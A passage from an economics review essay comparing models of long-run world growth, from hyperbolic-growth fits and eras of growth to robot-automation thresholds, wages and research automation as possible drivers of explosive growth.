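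| Since one million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| Since one million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | 2175 |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence against the formula. Adding nineteen years of data moved the predicted date of infinite output sixteen years later, because the economy kept growing more slowly than the formula implies. Ignoring the shocks, output would have had to grow by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 to reach infinity in 2047. World output had doubled since 2000, which takes growth of only 3.7 percent a year.

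Roodman reports this misfit himself. When he starts the simulations in 10,000 BCE, actual output mostly stays between their 40th and 60th percentiles. But when the model predicts each observation from the one before, its errors show a pattern. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is at successively higher percentiles of the predicted range, as growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the smooth curve. Since 1960, each observation has been at a lower percentile than the last, as growth has been slower than the curve.

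The model does worst on income per head, the quantity whose takeoff economists most want to explain. When the model is fitted to world income per head, its typical simulated path reaches infinity by 6600 BCE. Roodman warns that the formula suits output better, since nobody invests income per head in producing more income per head. Still, the smooth curve fits total output largely because total output before 1800 mostly tracked population. The model provides no comparable explanation of why income per head was flat for so long and then rose.

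Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. In one of his simulations, where production uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then collapses to zero.

His theoretical argument is stronger than the date. If investment can increase every input, including people and technology, growth stays constant only if the exponents balance exactly. Otherwise it speeds up or dies away. Economists get steady growth by assuming that some input grows independently at a steady rate. Yet income per head in the United States has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, and richer people no longer have more children, so higher income no longer speeds up growth by enlarging the population. Machines that did research could restore this feedback, with capital in place of people.

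### Separate eras of growth

In the population table, doublings took about a thousand years each over a long period, which suggests that history can also be read as eras of steady growth separated by jumps to a faster rate. Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes world output as a combination of three such eras: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew more than a hundred times as fast in the farming era as in the hunting era, and the increase from farming to industry was also more than a hundredfold.

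In the simplest version, output is a sum of terms that are all present from the start and grow at different constant rates. A fast-growing term barely affects the total while it is small. If it starts at a millionth of the economy and doubles every 15 years, it takes about 300 years to equal everything else, but it grows from 1 percent of that size to 100 percent in the last 100 years. Total growth accelerates sharply in that century even though each term's growth rate is constant. In Hansen and Prescott's model, factory productivity similarly grows unseen until it is high enough to matter.

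Hanson (2000) found that the Industrial Revolution was a smoother transition than the shift from hunting to farming, because industry complemented farming while farming replaced hunting. He also extrapolated to a fourth era, possibly within a century, in which output would double in days. Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, particularly since the dates and sizes of both depend on prehistoric figures.

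In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Garfinkel (2020) makes the most detailed case against the smooth curve. He argues that a jump at the Industrial Revolution fits the record at least as well as continuous acceleration does, and that the data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up beforehand. In the discussion below the post, he lists several alternatives to the smooth curve. Growth may have been steady within each era, as Hanson proposes, or it may have slowed until a breakthrough revived it. Garfinkel thinks growth before industry most likely followed no simple pattern, and that each era's way of living only set an upper limit on it.

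Roodman replied that Garfinkel tests the wrong claim, namely that the growth rate was proportional to output, as in Kremer's formula. Growth also accelerates without limit if its rate rises less than in proportion to output. Roodman also objected that one can't compare models without stating how large and how independent their errors should be. Another participant added that a model with three eras needs more parameters than a single curve, so any particular version of it deserves less confidence before one looks at the data.

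The two sides came close to agreeing that growth accelerated in episodes, which Roodman said may well have happened. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it put the chance of output as high as that of 1820 at about 1 in 10. That result is suggestive evidence against the model but hardly refutes it. He was more impressed by the radiocarbon studies that Garfinkel collected, which suggest that farming brought a distinct acceleration in each of several regions. Averaging across regions could hide such jumps in a smooth world total.

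Roodman also pointed out that a history of distinct eras doesn't rule out explosive growth. If each era is a hundred times faster than the last, new eras arrive ever more quickly. The difference between eras and smooth acceleration matters more for the near future. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends* notes that a theory of eras implies slower growth than smooth acceleration while the present era lasts, and possibly much faster growth afterward.

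### How the ancient series were made

All these disputes rest on a small set of numbers. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The atlas's figures after 200 BCE come largely from historical records such as Roman and Chinese censuses, while its earlier figures rely on archaeology and anthropology. For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer used three figures from a 1960 article by Edward Deevey.

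Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than about 30 percent, but Roodman explains that they agree partly because authors copy and adjust one another's figures. He uses error ranges from a climate-modelling database, which are plus or minus 5 percent in 1900, 25 percent in 1700, 75 percent in the year 1 and 100 percent in 10,000 BCE. He also found that a widely used figure of half a million people in the deep past comes from a calculation whose inputs give nearly ten million.

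Errors of this size matter more for growth rates than for levels. If the population in 5000 BCE was 8 million instead of 5 million, the first of the thousand-year doublings starts more than a millennium earlier. Another problem is that McEvedy and Jones, who compiled the figures, thought that population rises after a great invention and then levels off. Kremer notes that this belief should bias the figures against his smooth curve. It also makes the steps in the figures weaker evidence for separate eras than they look.

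The output series rest on even less evidence. Angus Maddison estimated world income per head for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for more frequent dates after that. His population figures are not a separate source, because What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that he used the same atlas to fill gaps and relied heavily on it for years before 1500.

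Roodman assumes a subsistence income of 400 dollars a year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. Between Maddison's early dates, he assumes that income per head rises and falls with population. His series therefore shows income per head falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, across the Black Death, although by most accounts the survivors became richer.

DeLong (1998) instead inferred incomes back to one million BCE from the relationship between income and population growth from the mid-nineteenth century to the mid-twentieth, when population grew faster in richer times. By his method, income per head rose by more than a fifth between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall. DeLong's preferred version also quadruples growth between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods, but makes no such allowance for earlier centuries. This adjustment by itself makes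 the Industrial Revolution look more abrupt, and Hanson's eras are based on this version.

A curve fitted to ancient output is partly fitted to the rule someone used to estimate missing values. Even careful statistical work cannot recover the growth rates of 3000 BCE from such data.

Ron Nielsen goes furthest, arguing in a series of papers from the 2010s that Maddison's figures contain no takeoff at all. He plots 1 divided by output against time. If the growth rate is proportional to output, this graph is a straight line, and he finds that it stays straight through the Industrial Revolution.

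The method can barely detect recent changes in growth. With population in billions, the reciprocal falls from 5.9 in the year 1 to 0.25 at four billion people and 0.19 at the 5.3 billion of 1990. If growth had stopped completely at four billion in the 1970s, the end of the line would have moved by only 1 percent of the graph's height. Maddison's series also has only one date between the years 1 and 1500, so there is little data to test a line fitted to that period. Total output can also follow a smooth path while income per head takes off, because growth can shift from increasing the population to raising incomes.

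### English wages and productivity

England has far better records than the world as a whole, with wages, prices and population estimates from the thirteenth century on. Wages alone are a misleading measure of productivity, since a plague can raise them without any new technology. But if population doubles and the wage stays the same, productivity must have risen. With an exponent on land of 0.3, it rose by 23 percent, a factor of 2^0.3.

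Gregory Clark made this comparison in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209–2004* (2005). The real wages of building workers had no trend before 1800, but from about 1640 England supported more people at a given wage than before. Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills, in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (2017), found that output per head had no trend until the 1660s. Its growth then accelerated twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it had begun.

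*When Did Growth Begin?* (Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, 2025) estimates productivity while allowing for the effect of population on wages. It finds no productivity growth before 1600, growth of about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

One can compare these rates with the smooth formula. Kremer's c, multiplied by world population and by a land exponent of a third, gives the growth of productivity:

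| Period | Estimated growth per decade, England | Growth per decade by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 1600–1800 | 2 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 1810–1860 | 5 percent | 1.9 percent |

Growth of 0.7 percent a decade would have raised productivity by more than a quarter between 1250 and 1600. The estimates show no such gain in that period, and then much faster growth than the formula gives. They cover only England, and Kremer says that institutions can outweigh population in a single country over a few centuries. But they are the best record available of an economy before and during a takeoff, and they don't look like one smooth curve.

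Growth also doesn't seem to have started at a single threshold around 1800, since it began two centuries earlier, before there were factories to switch to. The later acceleration fits Hansen and Prescott's model better, because Bouscasse and his colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land rather than to faster productivity growth.

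Other research also finds breaks, but with additive growth between them. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If TFP starts at 1 and gains 0.02 a year, it grows by 2 percent at first and by 1 percent once it has doubled. He also finds that the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, report strong evidence for the additive pattern across countries and periods. On this view, the growth rate falls within each era and rises only when a new one begins, rather than accelerating smoothly.

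Studies place the first English break at similar dates, from 1600 to the 1660s, but they draw on overlapping records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Where the two views differ

Many of the facts that people cite for one view fit both. Growth is much faster now than 10,000 years ago, large regions advanced further than small ones, and income per head was nearly flat for millennia before it rose sharply. Both a smooth acceleration in technology and Galor and Weil's threshold can produce all of this. The speed of the takeoff doesn't show which view is right either. Even in Hansen and Prescott's model, the transition takes three generations, which looks much like a smooth acceleration when world figures are 50 or 100 years apart.

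The views differ most clearly on the centuries before the takeoff. If growth accelerated all along, it should already have been rising then, roughly in step with population. The world figures show no such rise between 5000 BCE and 1500, but they are too poor to be strong evidence. The English figures are better, and they also show no rise between 1250 and 1600.

On the smooth view, growth should have kept accelerating after the takeoff, but it hasn't since the 1960s. The simple formula therefore doesn't describe the present. The feedback behind it could still be right, because population growth also slows in Kremer's fuller model once people are rich.

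The evidence therefore favours at least one real break, in England soon after 1600, over a single curve through all of history. The cause is much less clear, because a population threshold, better institutions or a new way of producing could each have started growth at that date, and a break in one country's productivity isn't enough to distinguish between them.

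## The view that machines replace labour once they are worth building

Machines that do people's work could play the role that population plays in Kremer's account of accelerating growth, because an economy can build as many of them as it can afford. In several economists' models, such machines are possible but at first cost more than they earn. Nobody builds them until they become cheap enough or labour becomes expensive enough, much as nobody in Hansen and Prescott's model opens a factory until it is profitable.

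### Hanson's machine workers

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, doubted that any single technology could cause very fast growth. Production needs inputs such as land, raw materials, energy and many kinds of skill, so when a technology makes one input cheap, the others soon become bottlenecks. To speed up the whole economy, a technology would have to raise the return on almost every kind of investment.

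Machines that can do any job might qualify, since nearly all production uses labour. Three years later, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put them into a standard growth model. With his numbers filled in, the production function is

Y = A · (L + M)^0.25 · K^0.5 · C^0.02

where M stands for machines that can replace people and C for ordinary computers, which only help them. K is all other capital, including education. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson chose this as a cautious assumption.

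He also assumes that population grows by 1.5 percent a year and TFP by 1 percent, and that the price of computers and machine workers halves every two years, a fall of about 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Buyers therefore lose money by buying early. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a machine that costs $100,000 has to earn about $40,000 a year, $5,000 to cover interest and $35,000 to cover the fall in its price. As long as a worker costs less than that, nobody buys the machine.

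In steady growth, ordinary capital grows as fast as output. Spending on computers does too, so their number grows faster than output by the 35 percent that their price falls. Before machine workers pay, the growth rate g therefore satisfies

g = 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.5g + 0.02(g + 35)

which gives 4.3 percent a year. Once machines do nearly all the work, labour expands like computers, and the equation becomes

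g = 1 + 0.5g + 0.27(g + 35)

This gives 45 percent a year, and output doubles about every 18 months.

Most of the increase in growth comes from the falling price of machines. If that price stopped falling, the same equations would give growth of 2.9 percent without machine workers and 4.3 percent with them. Hanson's tenfold acceleration therefore requires the cost of replacing a worker to keep falling as fast as the cost of computer hardware did in the late twentieth century.

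It also requires a great deal of saving. With the preferences Hanson assumed in his 1998 essay, people would invest about three quarters of output in the fast economy, compared with about 40 percent in the slow one. They would invest at the higher rate only because interest rates had risen above 45 percent.

In this simple version, machines become able to do every job at the same time. Hanson then lets them take over gradually, starting with the jobs in which people have the smallest advantage. Wages grow at the rate of output per head minus the rate at which people's share of jobs shrinks. When machines' share of jobs rises from 1 to 2 percent, people's share falls by only 1 percent, and cheaper computers raise output in the jobs people still do. When machines' share rises from 50 to 75 percent, people's share halves. Automation therefore raises wages early on and can lower them later.

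Machines could replace people quickly. Suppose people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. Hanson calculates that machines could go from doing a quarter of jobs to doing three quarters in four years if output per head grew by 22 percent a year. By his formulas, wages would fall by 20 to 25 percent in those years, while output per head more than doubled.

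Hanson's results are highly sensitive to how technology is assumed to improve. If it improves with production experience rather than at a fixed rate, reducing labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time of output from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate, and growth accelerates without limit. Hanson set this version aside to keep his estimates conservative. Its sensitivity to such small changes in the exponent also makes it hard to use for forecasting.

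### When the first robot pays

In the model that Trammell and Korinek build on Hanson's work, rising wages eventually make robots profitable even if robots never get cheaper. With K_E for capital used as equipment and K_R for capital built as robots, the production function is

Y = A · K_E^α · (L + q·K_R)^(1−α)

A unit of capital built as robots does the work of q people, so it costs 1/q to replace one worker.

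To find out when the first robot pays, compare what one more unit of capital adds in each use. As equipment it adds αY/K_E. As robots it adds q people's work, worth q(1−α)Y/(L + q·K_R). Before anyone has built a robot, all capital is equipment, so robots are the better use if q(1−α)/L exceeds α/K, or

K/L > (1/q) · α/(1−α)

TFP is on both sides and cancels out. It still matters indirectly, because capital per worker keeps rising only if technology improves.

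Suppose α is one third and each worker produces $100,000 a year with $300,000 of capital. The worker gets two thirds of the output, or $66,667, and the rest is an 11 percent return on the capital. A robot that does one worker's job saves $66,667 a year, which is what $600,000 of equipment earns at that rate. Robots are therefore worth buying if they cost less than $600,000 per worker replaced.

If the robot costs $2 million, nobody builds one until capital per worker reaches $1 million. If capital per worker grows 2 percent a year, that takes about 60 years. If the robot's cost also halves every five years, it takes less than 8 years.

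The shorter wait depends on robots already in use improving along with new ones, as they might through software updates. If they don't improve as new robots get cheaper, Hanson's point about buying early applies. A robot then has to earn about 25 percent of its cost each year, 11 percent for the ordinary return and 14 percent to cover the fall in its price. At today's wage, it could cost no more than $267,000 to be worth buying, and the wait is about 13 years.

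The model leaves out much that would affect a real purchase. It assumes that a robot lasts as long as other equipment and needs no electricity or repairs. A robot that wears out in five years would be worth buying only if it cost about $255,000 or less, while one that works three shifts does the work of three people and would be worth buying at up to $1.8 million. More important, the model treats labour as a single kind of work, so robots can replace people either in every job or in none, and it assumes that owners can turn equipment into robots and back at no cost.

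Economic historians have long argued that expensive labour encourages mechanization, an idea Trammell and Korinek trace at least to H. John Habakkuk's 1962 book on American and British technology. In *Automation and population growth*, Abeliansky and Prettner (2023) found that among 60 countries between 1993 and 2013, those with slower population growth adopted robots faster. When population growth was 1 percent higher, growth in robots per worker was about 2 percent lower. This supports the idea that scarce labour encourages automation, but industrial robots do a narrow range of jobs, so it doesn't show that rising wages would lead to machines that can do every job.

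### Growth after the crossing

Once robots pay, owners divide their capital so that the last unit earns the same in both uses. The production function then simplifies to

Y = A · α^α · (1−α)^(1−α) · q^(−α) · (L + qK)

Capital and labour now enter as a sum, as in the last row of Korinek's table of ages. The percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent, which is also capital's share of income, is

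θ = qK / (L + qK)

At the crossing, qK/L equals α/(1−α), so θ equals α, as it did before the crossing. θ then rises towards 1. In the example with a $600,000 robot, θ is one third when capital per worker is $300,000, one half at $600,000 and 90 percent at $5.4 million.

Growth therefore doesn't jump when robots first become worth building. With a constant population, output growth is the sum of TFP growth, θ times capital growth and, as robots get cheaper, θ−α times the rate at which q rises. The first two terms don't change suddenly at that point, and the third is zero because θ still equals α.

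Trammell and Korinek describe where this leads in the long run but don't simulate the path there. The table below comes from running their equations with the numbers in the example: each year, people save 21 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out, and TFP grows by 1.33 percent.

| Years after the first robot | Output growth if the robot's cost is constant | Output growth if the cost halves every five years |
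|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 5 | 2.0 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 | 2.1 percent | 10 percent |
| 15 | 2.2 percent | 16 percent |
| 20 | 2.2 percent | 25 percent |

With a constant cost, growth reaches only 2.9 percent after 50 years and 5.7 percent after 100. Crossing the threshold puts the economy on a path of accelerating growth, but people might not notice for decades. In this model, rapid improvement in robots produces a fast takeoff, while rising wages alone produce a slow one.

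### Whether people save enough

Sasaki (2022) shows in *Growth with Automation Capital and Declining Population* that crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee lasting growth if TFP is constant. His model is nearly the same as Trammell and Korinek's, and it has three outcomes, depending on the saving rate. If people save very little, nobody builds robots. If they save somewhat more, robots are built but growth still stops. Income per head grows for ever only if the saving rate is higher still.

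An economy of robots and equipment gets less output from each unit of capital than one with human workers. In the example, output per unit of capital is one third at the crossing and would fall to one ninth if robots did nearly all the work at the same level of TFP. Saving 21 percent of output would then add 2.3 percent to the capital stock each year, while 5 percent wore out. If TFP stopped rising when the first robot was built, growth would therefore end once capital per worker reached $525,000.

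For capital to sustain growth by itself, TFP would have to be 2.1 times as high as at the crossing, which takes 57 years if TFP grows 1.33 percent a year. If the robot's cost also halves every five years, capital can do so after about 7 years. The model therefore has two thresholds, one at which the first robot is worth building and a later one at which robots can sustain growth.

Sasaki applies the model to Japan, where population fell by 0.19 percent a year between 2010 and 2020. He finds that the saving rate of about 10 percent leads to an economy with some robots and no lasting growth, in which workers receive 20 percent of income. Growth would last if people saved more than 12.5 percent of income, and would be 1.3 percent a year if they saved 15 percent. These figures depend on setting both TFP and q to 1, which implies that capital earns 54 percent a year. If capital earned 11 percent,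 as in the example, people would have to save more than 61 percent of income for growth to last.

Saving also depends on who receives the income. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out that automation can reduce the wages that help pay for it. They define breakaway as the point when saving from the income of capital and machines covers all the investment that further automation needs.

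In the example, investment takes 21 percent of output. If workers saved nothing, the owners of capital would have to save 63 percent of their income at the crossing, about 32 percent once capital's share of income had reached two thirds, and 21 percent if they received all income. Breakaway therefore becomes easier as automation proceeds, provided that automation gets that far. Edhan and Hellman find that more automation can help to finance itself even when it slightly lowers total output, because it moves income to people who save.

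It is unclear whether the owners of machines would save enough. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues, who emphasize that people living mainly on capital income save more than wage earners. Trammell and Korinek also cite models that assume retirees, who spend their wealth, own most of the capital. The resulting lack of saving resembles Jones and Manuelli's case, in which young people can't afford to buy the capital stock out of their wages, and redistribution or inheritance could solve it in the same way.

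### The inference to full automation

Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth with a collapsing labour share "will likely prevail at some point in the future", even if machines don't improve quickly. If capital per worker keeps growing, it eventually exceeds any fixed threshold. At 2 percent growth, a robot that costs $20 million becomes worth building after about 177 years, and each tenfold increase in cost adds only 116 years.

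The argument assumes that people can build machines able to do all work at some cost. Trammell and Korinek defend this premise by saying that human abilities are finite, so machines that have all of them can also do any new job people might invent for themselves. That is plausible for work in which only the result matters, but it doesn't cover work that customers want a person to do, such as childcare or religious services, where a machine may not be a substitute at any price.

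The cost of a robot must also rise more slowly than wages. In the model, a robot costs a fixed amount of output, so it becomes cheaper relative to a worker every year. But if building and maintaining robots took a lot of human labour, and that labour didn't become more productive, the cost would rise with wages. For the $2 million robot, a cost that rises by 1 percent a year doubles the wait to about 120 years. If the cost rises by 2 percent a year, the robot never becomes worth building.

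Capital per worker also has to keep rising until it reaches the threshold. If technical progress stopped first, capital per worker would level off, possibly below the threshold. The inference is therefore much less secure for a crossing two centuries away than for one twenty years away.

Even if machines can do everything, owners may not use them for everything. Fortune (2026), summarising the economist Pascual Restrepo's work, reports his view that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computing power would be more valuable elsewhere. This is consistent with Trammell and Korinek's model, in which people also keep working after the crossing. Their claim is about growth and the division of income, and people can keep doing work that matters little for growth without slowing it.

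### Wages after the crossing

When a person and a robot do the same work, an employer will pay the same for either, so the wage equals the cost of renting a robot that replaces one worker, or r/q. Restrepo reaches the same rule for an economy that runs on computing power, where wages approach what the computing power needed to do a person's work would be worth in its best other use.

People often conclude that wages must collapse, since robots will be cheap. But r is not fixed. In Trammell and Korinek's model, better robots raise the return on capital, and the wage ends up proportional to A · q^(−α). It therefore grows at the rate

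g_A − α·g_q

where g_A is the growth of TFP and g_q the rate at which robots improve. If the robot's cost is constant, wages in the example keep rising by 1.33 percent a year, compared with 2 percent before the crossing. They fall only if robots improve by more than 4 percent a year, which means that their cost halves in less than about 17 years. If it halves every five years, wages fall by 3.3 percent a year.

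Wages in Hanson's model fall much faster, halving every two years along with the price of machines. Part of the difference is that machine prices fall faster in his model. The other main reason is that his interest rate is constant in steady growth, so a machine that costs half as much needs to earn only half as much. He notes that wages could fall below what people need to survive. People's incomes could still rise quickly if they owned a constant share of capital, including the machines.

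In a 2025 forum post, Trammell explains why cheap robots needn't lower wages by comparing their arrival to an increase in the human population. More workers need more equipment, and once the economy has accumulated it, wages return to their earlier level. A robot that does your job for a few cents of electricity makes that electricity more valuable, but doesn't by itself make your work less productive. If robots enter a single occupation in large numbers, though, wages there fall, and people who can't move to another occupation are worse off.

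Trammell summarizes the effect of abundant capital on the average wage as follows, assuming that technology which makes labour itself more productive stands still:

| If all inputs double, output | Machines and people are close but imperfect substitutes | Machines and people are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | uncertain | wages fall |
| doubles | wages rise | uncertain |
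| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

The table assumes that all capital is alike. Trammell thinks wages are more likely to fall because owners move capital away from workers. Suppose some firms use robots that produce goods without people, while other firms still combine people with equipment. If robots become more productive, owners shift capital to them until both uses earn the same return again, which leaves workers with less equipment. In Trammell and Korinek's version, with α at one third, wages rise only if the technology that workers use improves more than half as fast as robots do.

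Forecasts of the eventual wage level have little basis. In a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then stagnate at a low level once automation is complete. Trammell objects that the low level depends on which parameter of the production function one holds constant as machines become better substitutes for labour. Another choice fits today's economy equally well and gives a different wage, and he reports that Korinek agrees there is no particular justification for the original choice.

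The evidence is better for the rise in wages than for the later fall. According to *Resolving the Automation Paradox*, automation can raise wages while shrinking the labour share, because it adds more to output than it takes from workers' share. This holds up to a point that depends only on capital per worker. By the paper's estimates, the United States and eleven other industrialized countries are all below that point, so further automation should raise wages there. The estimates don't cover wages near full automation, where the labour share falls towards zero in all these models. People without capital would then depend on wages that make up a tiny part of the economy, even if those wages buy more than they do today.

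### Land and energy

Robots would make labour reproducible, but not land. As in the farming and industrial economies, output would eventually grow at the rate of TFP growth divided by the exponent on the fixed inputs. If the reproducible inputs together have a constant exponent of θ, that rate is

g_Y = g_A / (1−θ)

With TFP growth of 1 percent a year and a constant population, output grows by 1.5 percent a year if capital's share of income, θ, is one third. If machines take over labour's share and resources keep 5 percent, θ rises to 0.95 and output grows by 20 percent a year. A fixed resource stops growth from accelerating forever, but the growth rate can still rise by a very large amount.

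The result depends heavily on the share of resources. Growth would be 10 percent a year if the share were 10 percent, and 5 percent a year if it were 20 percent. Trammell and Korinek see no appreciable rise in the share so far. They add that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface, and that the earth's crust contains enough rare-earth metals if there is energy to extract them.

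If energy use grew in step with output, growth of 20 percent a year would use up the factor of 5,000 in 47 years, while growth of 1.5 percent would take more than five centuries. An earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's review treats explosive growth as a path an economy might follow for some time, until land or energy limits it.

Resources would limit growth sooner if machinery couldn't easily replace them. With an elasticity of substitution below 1, the share of income that goes to resources rises as machinery becomes more plentiful. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the share starts at 5 percent, it reaches one half once machinery has grown 19-fold relative to resources. TFP growth of 1 percent then supports output growth of only about 2 percent. Machinery growing at 20 percent a year would expand 19-fold in 16 years.

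Technology that gets more out of each acre or unit of energy can prevent this if it improves quickly enough. Trammell and Korinek think it has kept the resource share low so far, because studies often find that energy and other inputs are poor substitutes in the short run and better ones over longer periods. An economy that doubles every four years would have less time to adjust. They think automation in the near future would still bring a substantial period of accelerating growth, because growth begins to slow only after the resource share has risen a long way.

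Land also makes the outlook for wages worse. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and technology improves both equally, wages stagnate, because each additional robot leaves less land for everyone. If technology improves only machines, wages fall, but this decline requires very close substitution. With a resource share of 5 percent, wages still rise when only machines improve if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below 20.

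## The view that the threshold lies in automating research

In the robot models, machines grow in number but don't invent anything, and nothing in the economy affects the rate of TFP growth. Many forecasts of very fast growth assume that machines will do research, so that higher output pays for more research, which raises output further.

### How hard ideas are to find

Economists usually describe research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

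g_A = c · A^(−β) · L^λ

Here g_A is again TFP growth, L is now the number of researchers and c is a constant. The parameter β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 3, the same researchers achieve only an eighth of their former growth rate once TFP has doubled. λ measures how well research runs in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number raises the rate by only 41 percent, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Kremer's main model is the case in which β is 0 and λ is 1.

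With β above zero, TFP can grow steadily only if the number of researchers grows too:

g_A = (λ/β) · g_L

One can therefore estimate λ/β by comparing the growth of technology with the growth of research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, does this, and Trammell and Korinek put its estimate for the whole economy at about one third. At that value, TFP growth of 1.3 percent a year requires research effort to double every 18 years. People can't sustain that forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher.

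### The old feedback with machines in place of people

In his 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson argued, like Roodman, that machines could restore Kremer's feedback between population and ideas. Output would fund AI systems, which would find ideas that raised output further. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, and thought it plausible before 2100.

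Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a similar case in a 2023 review of the arguments. One of their main arguments is increasing returns to scale, which Besiroglu also discusses in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. Doubling machines, workers and the stock of ideas together more than doubles output, because everyone can use the same idea at once. This doesn't lead to runaway growth as long as output can't be invested in more workers, but AI would make that possible. Erdil and Besiroglu found most of the counterarguments unlikely to be decisive, but thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, partly because of possible regulation and physical bottlenecks.

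### The condition for hyperbolic growth

Increasing returns aren't enough if ideas get harder to find quickly. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out how strong the feedback has to be. Suppose that capital does research, with an exponent of ξ:

g_A = c · A^(−β) · K^ξ

If machines do all the research, ξ equals λ. If they do half of the research tasks, it is half of λ. With a constant number of workers, output is proportional to A · K^α. If capital stays in proportion to output, then K is proportional to A · K^α as well, and solving for K gives

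K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

Putting this into the research equation gives

g_A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

This is the feedback formula from the first section, with ε equal to ξ/(1−α) − β. Growth is hyperbolic if

ξ/(1−α) > β

The left-hand side is the percentage by which research expands when technology improves by 1 percent, and the right-hand side is the percentage by which research must expand to keep growth from slowing.

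With λ = 1, β = 3 and α = 1/3, the left-hand side is 1.5 if machines do all the research but people keep their present role in production. Each improvement then makes possible only half of the extra research that the next one needs, so growth doesn't explode. If machines take over production too, and natural resources keep 5 percent of income, α rises to 0.95 and the left-hand side to 20. A fixed resource with that share kept growth finite in the robot models, but it doesn't here, because TFP growth accelerates.

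Even when machines do all the research, whether growth becomes hyperbolic also depends on capital's role in production. With these numbers, it does so only if capital's exponent in production exceeds two thirds.

The condition is a poor basis for predicting dates. If growth starts at 1.3 percent and ε is 17, the formula reaches infinity in less than five years. This happens only because the derivation assumes that capital keeps pace with output however fast output grows, and nobody could build factories that quickly.

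Research automation can also matter a great deal without crossing the threshold. Suppose machines multiply research effort tenfold overnight, while α stays at one third. TFP growth jumps from 1.3 to 13 percent a year, halves within about five years and is back at 1.3 percent after 46. By then TFP is 4.6 times its starting level, compared with 1.8 times if it had grown by 1.3 percent throughout. A tenfold increase in research effort is plausible. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, which is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This computing capacity has doubled about every ten months.

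Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. This happens when machines produce all goods and technology improves steadily. In the second, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They show that automating all research can produce the second kind, even if only people make goods. In the notation used here, that result requires β to be below 1, but the economy-wide estimate, which Charles Jones helped to produce, is three times that limit.

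They also show that growth can become infinite before machines do everything. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in both research and production, and β is 0.5, so the left-hand side of the condition is 1 and growth explodes. With β at 3, machines would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks in both. The example assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. At a lower elasticity, the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. This is why Jones (2025) makes the strength of bottlenecks one of the three key determinants in his model of how AI affects different research fields.

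### Chips and software

The economy-wide value of β may be the wrong one for AI, because some technologies improve much faster than others for the same growth in research.

| Field | λ/β | β if λ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 1/3 | 3 |
| Whole economy, adjusted for researchers' ability | 3/5 | 1.7 |
| AI software | about 1, or higher | 1 or lower |
| Computer chips | 5 | 0.2 |

The second row comes from work by Ekerdt and Wu that Trammell and Korinek cite. As more of the population went into research, the average researcher became less able, so measured effort grew faster than effective effort. AI avoids this problem because a company can run many copies of its best model. At this value, automating research alone still falls just short of the threshold, at 1.5 against a threshold of 1.7.

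The figure for chips reflects that their efficiency doubled about every 18 months while the research workforce grew a fifth as fast. It doesn't account for what chip designers learned from other industries, so the true return may be lower.

Estimates of λ/β for AI software depend on what one counts. Trammell and Korinek cite a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who found that the computation needed for a given AI capability has tended to halve each year, which means that software efficiency has doubled. The number of AI researchers has grown more slowly than efficiency, which puts λ/β above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the computation needed falls by two thirds a year, while research staff and computing for experiments each triple, which makes λ/β exactly 1.

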